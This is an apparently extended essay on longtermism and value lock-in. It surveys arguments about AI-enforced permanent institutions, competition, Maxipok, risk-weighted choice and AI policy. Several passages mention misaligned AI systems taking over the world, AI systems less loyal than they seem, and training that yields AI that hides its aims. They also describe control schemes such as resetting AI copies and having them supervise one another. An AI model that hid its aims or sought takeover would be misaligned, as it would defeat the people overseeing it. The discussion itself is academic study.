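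Extra copies would protect these minds from random damage. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, compares them every year and corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a given bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping each year, the majority will get that bit wrong about once in 3,400 years. With nine copies, this will happen about once in 80 million years. (Real hardware is far more reliable than this.) Each extra pair of copies makes errors roughly thirty times rarer, so a modest number of copies is enough even for enormous stretches of time. The calculation fails if something damages all the copies together, such as a meteor hitting the building. The institution would therefore keep them in many different places, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

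It is less certain that AI systems would carry out the stored values. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, but Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. Its founders might also accept systems whose values only roughly matched theirs, since the alternative is to trust a long series of human successors.

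Even an aligned system's values might drift, because it has to keep learning. If those values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could change them. To prevent this, the institution could reset its systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order and compare their answers. It could forbid anyone to consider arguments that reliably unsettled the copies. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy and even technological progress altogether.

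These measures seem likely to work for an institution that is willing to stagnate, but Finnveden and his co-authors concede that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They add that if moral reflection would lead people from very different starting points to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep their original values. The distribution would still narrow, but towards those shared conclusions.

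Natural disasters are a fairly small threat to such an institution. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or one every million years on average. AI systems would also be harder to wipe out than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, but machines could run on nuclear or stored energy until the dust cleared.

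Human opponents have ended far more regimes. In *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson observes that governments fall when people with enough of the local military power coordinate to rebel. A totalitarian state therefore has to spy on its people, and even more on the officials who do the spying. Loyal AI systems would remove this problem. They could also do all the essential work, so a strike wouldn't threaten the institution. In 2022, chips that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so a much richer world might be able to afford a separate AI guard for every person. Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

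All this assumes that AGI exists and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that lock-in would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. They are especially confident that, under these conditions, a society could last for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that one could last for trillions of years.

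But they claim only that this is feasible, and the future may not depend heavily on what people do now. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goal they couldn't change later, or perhaps most people would come to agree about what is good if they thought about it long enough. If nobody solves alignment, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so that failure wouldn't necessarily keep the future open.

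### Stability as a by-product

Stability may not require a deliberate project such as a permanent constitution that AI systems enforce. Finnveden and his co-authors think the world's values might settle by default under four conditions: technological maturity, human immortality, cheap and lasting alignment of AI with any goal, and AI systems equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. Together, these would remove most of what has changed societies' values in the past. MacAskill describes several developments that could have a similar effect, and people would have ordinary reasons to pursue most of them.

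One way advanced AI could narrow the future is by letting rulers live much longer. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, rulers usually lose power in other ways, and immortality would do little by itself to prolong their rule.

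People may also design their successors. Most new beings after AGI will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator could use this power to create a population that sincerely supports him, without needing spies or prisons. But designing successors could also narrow the future without anyone intending it. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that gave its successors the values it thought best could end moral progress.

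People might change themselves too. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. Social pressure might lead moderate people to do something similar, such as making their loathing of racism or communism permanent. Some preferences are also self-perpetuating. Someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to go on wanting to obey, has little reason to undo the choice.

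Concentrated power would remove competition as a source of change. A dictator might still give up power or reconsider his values, so dictatorship alone doesn't determine the future. But MacAskill thinks dictatorship makes permanent rule more likely and serious reflection less likely, since nobody can force a dictator to answer an argument.

If defence becomes much easier than attack, several rival powers could each keep what they have forever. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until armies found ways around them, but star systems might always be easier to defend than to attack. In that case, the first division of space could decide who holds power for billions of years, even if the people who wrote the rules thought they were only settling a property question. A first-come rule would give most of space to the groups that were strongest at the time, and an auction would favour the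 richest.

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which nearly all possible technologies have been invented, so new inventions no longer disrupt society. It may never arrive, and Nielsen's view that almost all possible technologies will never be invented is a good reason to doubt that it will. But stability may not require it, because disruption could fade as discoveries became rarer. A sufficiently dominant coalition could also survive most inventions by adopting them before its rivals could use them.

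### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders don't need to plan for permanent rule, because at each stage they have the usual reasons to extend their time in power.

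Longer terms aren't enough to make lock-in permanent. The risk of losing power in each term also has to shrink quickly. If the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term, however long it is, they have about a 35% chance of staying in power through the first ten terms, which last a little over 10,000 years, and about a 12% chance of lasting twenty terms, or roughly 10 million years. If the terms continue, they will almost certainly lose power eventually. But if the risk halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to shrink, such as better surveillance and forecasting, but doesn't estimate how fast.

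People could also start narrowing the future for other reasons. AGI might speed up wars and technological change so much that several lifetimes' worth of upheaval happened in a few years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders might have to make society much more stable just to survive. Once they had set up the necessary monitoring and enforcement, making that stability last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

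A small chance of lock-in may also add up over time. If the world has a 1% chance of entering a permanent state each century, the chance that it does so is 63% within 10,000 years and 99% within 50,000. This argument fails if the chance per century falls towards zero quickly enough. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that making every such state very unlikely for good would itself be a kind of stability, because society would have locked in its openness.

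### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, a judgement he doesn't derive from data or a model. As a made-up example, suppose a broad coalition and a single ruler are equally likely to write the rules for the first AI-run institutions. The future's value averages 80 if the coalition writes them and 20 if the ruler does, and a variance of 1,800 remains either way. Each average is 30 away from today's average of 50, so by the law of total variance (the earlier formula for today's variance), the event settles $30^2 = 900$ of a total of 2,700, or one third. A variance this large requires some futures to be worth less than 0 or more than 100, which the scale allows.

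It may seem surprising that MacAskill expects extinction and AI takeover to account for less than half of the reduction, since those events would change so much. But learning whether an unlikely event has happened usually settles little. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, that it would make the future worth 0 and that today's average is still 50. The average if humanity avoids it must be about 55.6. Learning whether the catastrophe happened would then settle

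$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 55.6^2 \approx 278$$

of the 900, so most of the reduction would come from differences among the futures in which humanity stays in control. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the same calculation gives 625, and the catastrophe accounts for most of the reduction. The balance tips at about 15%. On these numbers, someone who is much more worried about AI takeover than MacAskill could accept his one-third estimate and reject his explanation of it.

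His views about extinction make his explanation more plausible. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If he is right, another civilisation would often replace ours after extinction, so we would learn less about the future's value from knowing whether humans had died out.

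### A future that nobody chooses

Competition could also narrow the future while power stays divided. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers fled, died or took up farming. Nobody decided that nearly everyone should farm, and nobody at the time could have organised the world to prevent it.

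Assadi thinks that humanity can choose its future only if at least one of three conditions holds. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could achieve the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so easy that a community could ignore its competitors. If $G$, $C$ and $D$ stand for these conditions and $E$ for an evolutionary future, then

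$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G)\,P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G \text{ or } C).$$

If each factor is 50%, an evolutionary future has a probability of at least 12.5%. Someone who gives the same figure for all three would have to put each at about 21% or less to bring the lower limit below 1%. (Assadi calculates all this on the assumption that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first, so the overall probability is lower.)

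The factors are easy to misjudge because the conditions affect one another. For example, if defence is very easy, conquering the world is hard. The absence of a world government is therefore some evidence that defence has the advantage, which makes the last factor smaller. But meeting a condition for a while may not be enough. A world government that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

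An evolutionary future could be narrow because the same practices keep winning. In recent centuries, rapid technological change has kept altering which practices win, and wealth has let people keep many practices that don't help them compete. But if technology stopped changing, competition would have far more time to eliminate less efficient practices. Assadi describes digital minds that gradually lose every trait that doesn't help them work, and space colonists who use all their resources to produce more colonists.

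It is less clear that competition would determine what people value. AI systems with different final goals may all see that they need to work hard and acquire resources, so they might behave alike while they compete. If they later became safe from attack, they could turn to their different goals. Competition would then have narrowed their behaviour for a time without making their goals any less varied. It would narrow their goals too if they never became safe, or if competing changed what they wanted.

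Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad. His three conditions, a world government, binding agreements and secure borders, would let humanity choose its future, but they would also let whoever held power make a bad choice permanent. Measures against unintended narrowing could therefore make deliberate narrowing more likely.

### Why the turbulence might continue

Political history gives plenty of reason to doubt that anything lasts. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past states fell for particular reasons, many of which advanced technology could remove. How convincing this is depends on what might keep each of these causes of change going.

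| Source of change | Past example | What could end it | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | World government, lasting treaties or easy defence | Evenly matched rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist states | Longer lives or digital minds | Minds that change without dying |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity | A supply of inventions that never runs out |
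| Rebellion | Armies have joined coups | Loyal AI soldiers and police | AI systems that are less loyal than they seem |
| Natural events | Floods and disease upset governments | Better forecasts and many backups | Rare events that nobody foresaw |

Finnveden and his co-authors say their list of causes of change isn't exhaustive. Removing all the known causes would make the future more stable but wouldn't guarantee that it settles, because an unknown cause could remain.

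Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Cities and nations can last a very long time and still change greatly. Software doesn't die, but people keep changing it and it often stops working properly. He also thinks MacAskill confuses two processes, one in which a single power with stable values takes over the world and another in which competition favours certain values. He says MacAskill offers only one scenario for the takeover that seems remotely adequate, in which an AI system very rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson doubts this will happen.

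He is right about immortality, but Finnveden and his co-authors don't rely on it alone. Their institution keeps checking its AI systems against stored originals and resetting them, which cities and nations can't do with their citizens. The harder problem is that constant checking slows an institution down, and it may have to forbid useful ideas. A power without rivals can tolerate this, but one with ambitious neighbours might lose to them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether serious competition will end.

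In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) responds to Hanson, who had criticised his writing on lock-in. Karnofsky accepts that technology seems less likely to end competition between societies than to end ageing, rebellion or natural disruption, but he gives three ways competition might still end. Whoever first automates scientific research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

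Karnofsky adds that competition could continue and still end predictably, with the most productive and aggressive beings filling most of the galaxy. Hanson's objection may therefore refute the idea of lock-in by a government without showing that the future stays open. Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future: one in which governments fix whatever they choose, one in which competition leads somewhere predictable, and one that stays truly dynamic. He thinks the dynamic one might need deliberate measures to protect it. He is far from confident in all this, and says most of his wider argument about this century's importance would hold without lock-in.

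Finally, Hanson doubts that anything a dominant power fixes now could last forever, because he expects Earth's civilisation to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to end a lock-in. But even a lock-in that ended after a billion years would have settled a great deal, since that is about 100,000 times as long as people have been farming.

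Distance could also undo lock-in. Settlements in different galaxies couldn't communicate usefully, so a mistake in one could develop for millions of years before the others heard of it. Finnveden and his co-authors think each expedition could carry the same stable values and a fixed procedure for settling differences if two settlements met. This works only if each settlement can keep its values from drifting without outside help, which is the least certain part of their argument.

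Even if the settlements drifted apart, the total value of the future could become easier to predict, just as the average of many coin tosses is. If 10,000 settlements change independently and the value of each has a variance of 1,600, their average value has a variance of 0.16. There would be more kinds of society than ever, but the good and bad ones would largely cancel out. But if the settlements all started with the same flaw or faced the same competitive pressure, they wouldn't drift independently, and their average would still depend on what happened at the start.

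### More options first, fewer outcomes later

Options might therefore grow quickly as AI improves, and the number of likely outcomes might fall later as some group secures its position or competition settles into a pattern. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass. People can shape the glass while it is hot, but it may cool into something beautiful or deformed, or shatter. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical discussion of the book, calls three of its claims contentious: that society is fairly easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity".

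A world government at technological maturity might be able to bring about more futures than any earlier society could, yet be almost certain to choose one of a few. Most people living under it might have very little influence over that choice.

The claim that options will grow is better supported, since it requires only that some of the new capabilities be usable. Later narrowing is plausible, and if AGI and reliable alignment both arrive, there is a strong case that a dominant power could make it last for millions of years. It is much less certain that such a power will emerge, and narrowing through competition depends on unsettled questions about coordination and defence. The claim about timing has the weakest support. MacAskill expects AGI to compress many of the relevant developments into years or decades, so he thinks the future could go from open to largely settled quite suddenly. If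 those developments came slowly, the period with many options and many likely outcomes could last for centuries.

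## What is the case for narrowing the distribution?

If the range of possible futures is likely to shrink anyway, people have a reason to influence which ones remain. They might narrow it to prevent the worst outcomes, to reach the best ones, to avoid risking the whole future, or to make the future easier to predict. These aims call for different actions, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

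### Removing the worst outcomes

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. He argues that a surviving civilisation could last so long and grow so large that even slightly improving the chance of survival would do more good than almost anything else. For utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk, Bostrom wrote, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

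The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes. To show what this leaves out, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript $b$ for doing nothing and $x$ for taking the action. If catastrophe is worth 0, the action adds

$$P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

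The first term on the right is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from improving the futures in which we avoid catastrophe, and Maxipok leaves it out.

The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without such a government, creating one lowers the average from 99 to 95. Following Maxipok would still mean creating the government, which would narrow the distribution and remove its worst outcome but make it worse overall.

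The figures are illustrative, and if the risk were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice. The example shows that preventing catastrophe requires sacrifice, and that someone who follows Maxipok will accept it however large it is.

The rule would hold if Dichotomy, the strict two-peaked picture of future value, were true. No action could then make the surviving futures 5% worse, so the second term would always be close to zero, and an action that does nearly as much good as possible would also have to do nearly as much as possible to prevent catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledged this limit, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the likely scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

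One argument for Dichotomy is that people soon have enough for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. As people become extremely rich, even those who care only slightly about doing good might therefore spend nearly everything on it, and most surviving civilisations would end up near the top in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that selfish or mistaken desires can also be unlimited. Someone might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies, or keep building temples. Great wealth would then go to whatever people never tire of, which might have little value.

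A different defence of Maxipok is that only catastrophes have permanent effects, because the effects of everything else eventually fade. But if the effects of dictatorships also fade, this supports only a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Even an AI takeover that killed every human wouldn't violate that rule, since the AI systems would carry on as such a civilisation. The narrower rule therefore doesn't cover much of what Bostrom and his followers want to prevent.

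In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) propose working on a wider set of "grand challenges", including improving the futures in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* limits these to decisions that change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Reducing existential risk would still be a large part of that work.

Ord wants the risk of catastrophe to be permanently low. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that quotes at length from his book *The Precipice*, explains why one safe century isn't enough. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be

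$$(1-0.01)(1-0.009)(1-0.0081)\cdots \approx 90.5\%.$$

According to the post, a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

Ord describes this as a risk budget that all future generations have to share. Staying within this budget need not take more effort every century, because some achievements, such as good institutions for managing risk, would protect many centuries at once. The world might also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

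Lock-in escape velocity depends on the same arithmetic. A government that wants to rule forever might also use some of the same means, including surveillance and global policing. Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so his test would rule out a safe tyranny, but it might allow a somewhat worse society that isn't a dystopia.

He doesn't want to settle everything else yet. In his plan, humanity first reaches safety, then spends a long period reflecting on what to do, and only then tries to achieve its potential. Reaching safety could even widen the range of possible futures. Suppose that extinction has a 50% chance and that eight kinds of surviving society split the other 50% equally. The entropy is 2.5 bits. If extinction becomes impossible and the eight societies remain equally likely, the entropy rises to 3 bits.

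### Aiming at a small target

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most futures in which humanity survives are close to the best. If they are right, treating those futures alike could do real harm. In their view, which they call "no easy eutopia", only a narrow range of the likely futures would capture most of the value that humanity could achieve, unless people make a serious and coordinated effort to reach the best ones. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and free and still make a terrible mistake about how to treat digital minds, how many people to create or what to do with the resources of space.

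If a serious mistake on any one issue loses most of the value, good outcomes quickly become rare as the number of issues grows. With ten such issues and an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is about 11%. Settling one issue correctly in advance raises this only to 13%. But if all ten answers depended on a single thing, such as whether people think carefully before they make permanent decisions, the chance would be 80%. So even if few possible futures are good, it may be better to improve how people decide than to decide particular issues for them.

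A utopia could miss more than 99% of the best possible value, although common sense suggests a larger target. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a utopia of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Intuitively, no future could be so much better that we should give this up for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But that intuition shows only that the utopia has at least a thousandth of the best possible value.

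The evidence on how much better things could get is thin. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a preliminary survey that *Beyond Existential Risk* cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the paper also reports informal polls in which most people would refuse a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may just be afraid of dying, or unable to imagine such a life. We can infer little from any of this about minds very different from ours.

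Even a very rare outcome can be easy to reach if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for the ones that do. Natural selection has also produced wings more than once. The essay considers two ways a civilisation might reach the best futures without anyone directing it. Most people with power might come to hold the right moral view and care enough to act on it, or only some of them might, and then trade with the rest.

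The essay gives reasons to doubt that widespread agreement will emerge. People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but partly because these are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more directly, that agreement could break down. Someone who values only pleasure might want to become a mind in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfying preferences might think such a mind barely worth creating. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. With more reflection, small differences between their views could become large, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions are far apart after a hundred miles.

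Past moral progress isn't very reassuring either. Many oppressed groups won their rights by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain. Advanced AI could resolve some moral disagreements by correcting factual and logical errors, but people who started with different values and methods of reflection could still reach different conclusions.

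Trade could help even if most people never agree. Suppose ten groups have different moral views, only one of which is right, and any use of resources but the best is worth almost nothing. If a central authority picks one view at random and applies it everywhere, there is a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth about 0. If the groups divide the resources equally instead, the future is worth 10 for certain. The averages are the same, so central control is better only if the authority can pick the right view more reliably than chance. But if the groups can trade, and the nine mistaken ones care mostly about Earth and its surroundings, the group with the right view could give up its share of those in return for distant galaxies and end up with far more than a tenth of everything. It would gain nothing if all ten groups wanted every galaxy for different purposes.

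Forethought thinks that partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. Hearing some of the arguments for this route moved him closer to 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5% to 10%. These are personal judgements, and even at 10%, most of the possible value would be lost on average.

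If the best futures are only a small share of the possible ones, we therefore have a reason to concentrate probability on them once somebody knows which they are. Before then, a central authority might confidently pursue the wrong future, and if it succeeded, the error would be permanent.

### Disliking risk

Expected value ignores spread, so a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 have the same expected value. Many people would take the sure 50, and some would accept a good deal less to avoid the gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first doesn't seem irrational.

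The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. Take three outcomes with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$ and probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The value of the gamble is

$$u_1 + R(p_2+p_3)(u_2-u_1) + R(p_3)(u_3-u_2).$$

The formula starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement weighted by $R(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting at least that much. The function $R$ represents the person's attitude to risk and rises continuously from $R(0)=0$ to $R(1)=1$. If $R(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If $R(p)=p^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25, less than a sure 40.

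With this weighting, the four equally likely futures in the earlier made-up case are worth only 30, so the sure 40 beats them too, despite its lower mean. (The numbers now have to measure goodness directly, for instance in years of happy life, because a scale based on gambles has the assumption that spread doesn't matter built in.) But the theory doesn't penalise all spread, because a risk-averse person still welcomes improvements to the best outcomes. If the best outcome of the gamble rises from 100 to 200, the variance quadruples, but the gamble's value rises from 25 to 50.

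Pettigrew applies the theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that ensure humanity a long future and improve the lives in it. In his model, a donor can do nothing, give to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to one that works towards a painless end for humanity. There are four possible futures, and he measures their value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness:

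- a long happy future, worth $10^{19}$, with a probability of 1 in 100,000
- a long miserable future, worth $-10^{19}$, with a probability of 1 in 10 million
- extinction within a century, worth $10^4$, with a probability of 1 in 100
- a long mediocre or shorter happy future, worth $10^{11}$, with the remaining probability.

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. Preventing extinction clearly has the highest expected value, adding about a billion happy years. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000.

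Risk aversion reverses the order. Preventing extinction makes both extreme futures more likely in the same proportion, so the choice depends mainly on how heavily each one counts. Pettigrew's probabilities give these weights:

| Weighting | Long happy future | Long miserable future | Which counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (expected value) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Happy, by 100 times |
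| $p^{1.5}$ | about 1 in 32 million | about 1 in 7 million | Miserable, by about 5 times |
| $p^2$ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million | Miserable, by 2,000 times |

Under the theory, with either risk-averse weighting, hastening extinction is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than preventing extinction. With these numbers, the ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.4. This isn't extreme caution, since someone with the slightly more cautious weighting $p^{1.5}$ would still turn down a sure 35 for an even chance of 0 or 100, though they would accept a sure 36.

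Pettigrew also argues that the recommendation may apply to people who don't mind risk themselves. He imagines a climber leading eight roped hikers up a dangerous slope. All value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three of them would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who make a risky choice for others should give extra weight to the risk-averse. He doesn't give the most cautious person a veto, since that could rule out building any nuclear power station. But most people are averse to risk, and he expects future populations to be too.

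One might object that this way of choosing can go against the preferences of everyone it affects. Suppose Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. Both would rather Ann faced a gamble on a coin toss and Bob got nothing than Bob faced the same gamble and Ann got a small sure gain. But the second option produces a larger total however the coin lands, so the theory recommends it. Pettigrew answers that maximising expected total value leads to the same choice, so the problem can't be specific to risk aversion.

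His result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction but is more sensitive to other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the weighting $p^{1.5}$ favours preventing extinction, though at $p^{1.6}$, a slightly more cautious weighting, his result holds even if they make it eight times as good. If the two charities also greatly improve the quality of whatever future occurs, the recommendation soon reverses at $p^{1.5}$ but not at $p^2$.

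Pettigrew concludes that longtermist values and moderate risk aversion can together recommend working towards extinction. He doesn't conclude that anyone should do so, and he says he doesn't know which part of the argument to give up. Many readers will take the result as a refutation of the values or of the idea that morality is only about outcomes. Others could reject the risk aversion and insist on maximizing expected value. Pettigrew hopes only that people will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions, and says he doesn't want donors to change direction because of the paper.

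*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion without risk aversion. If there is a low limit on how good a future can be but no limit on how bad, a future that filled all $10^{22}$ or so reachable star systems with suffering would be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as a utopia near the upper limit is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad on average. In both arguments, extinction looks attractive only because it prevents long-lasting misery. Removing the miserable futures while keeping the happy ones would be better than extinction on either theory of choice, and it wouldn't require narrowing the range of futures from above.

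### Reducing uncertainty about AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions remaining in control. They accept that other experts expect something much more dangerous and that this disagreement is unlikely to go away. Averaging the experts' probabilities of catastrophe wouldn't help much, because there are no similar enough past events or precise models to base them on, and the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

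They would start with research on what happens after companies release AI systems. Very little is known about how criminals and other hostile users employ these systems, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover an unrepresentative selection of failures. Governments could pay for better studies and for collaborations between researchers who disagree. They could also require companies to report how people use their systems and how the systems fail. Officials could tell researchers which evidence would help them, such as how much risk a freely downloadable model adds beyond that of existing tools.

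Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to consider how every AI policy affects the supply of evidence. For example, openly released models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, but a company that keeps its model private can more easily monitor what users do with it.

All this would narrow the range of outcomes that forecasters think possible, but it wouldn't by itself change the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate a related point with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty without changing the asteroid's course.

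Knowledge can improve the future when somebody acts on it. In the earlier example, governments could remove a risk of extinction by forming a world government that would make the future 5% worse. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 8%, it averages 4%, so without further information they should do nothing, and the future is worth 96 on average. If they first find out which it is, they can form the world government only when the risk is 8%. The future is then worth either 100 or 95, which averages 97.5. Finding out is worth 1.5, entirely because it lets them choose differently.

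Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk of an asteroid strike, which further observation can settle, with the risk of nuclear war, which observation is unlikely to settle because the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet. They think the chance of AI systems catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals is more like the asteroid risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, argues that this risk is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI, on hostile users and on unexpected behaviour by the systems themselves.

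The critic is right about hostile users, since no measurement today can reveal what a terrorist will decide in ten years. But experiments can provide evidence about whether a particular way of training AI tends to produce systems that hide their aims. Research will probably reduce our uncertainty about AI systems faster than our uncertainty about what people will do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience as well as knowledge. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example with early-warning systems and better defences against attacks that AI makes easier. These measures would reduce the harm from a shock even if nobody saw it coming, so they would directly improve the lower tail. The critic thinks this advice may well still be sound even if AI turns out not to be normal technology.

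### When no outcome is terrible

The four arguments differ even when no catastrophe is possible. Suppose the future will be worth either 60 or 100, at even odds, and someone could guarantee that it is worth 80. Bostrom's rule gives no reason to do so, because every outcome is already acceptable, and neither does Ord's aim of lasting safety. Someone aiming at a small target would want to make 100 more likely, but guaranteeing 80 rules it out. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, people would find out which future is coming, which is useful if they can still change it.

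Only risk aversion favours the sure 80 over the gamble. With the weighting $p^2$, the gamble is worth 70, so a risk-averse person would accept any sure amount above 70 instead. This supports narrowing itself, but it depends on a theory of choice that, combined with longtermist values, can imply that we should end humanity. Preventing catastrophe has much broader support, but it doesn't require narrowing the distribution above the lower tail.

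## What is the case for keeping it wide?

The main reason to keep many futures possible, apart from the worst ones, is that people will probably know more later. Anyone who settles the future today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate the value of that chance in papers about whether to cut down forests.

### The cost of deciding too early

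Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. If officials wait, they can still build the road later, but once they build it they can't get the old forests back. Analysts often replace each uncertain benefit with its average value. Henry showed that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for people who are neutral about risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached much the same conclusion.

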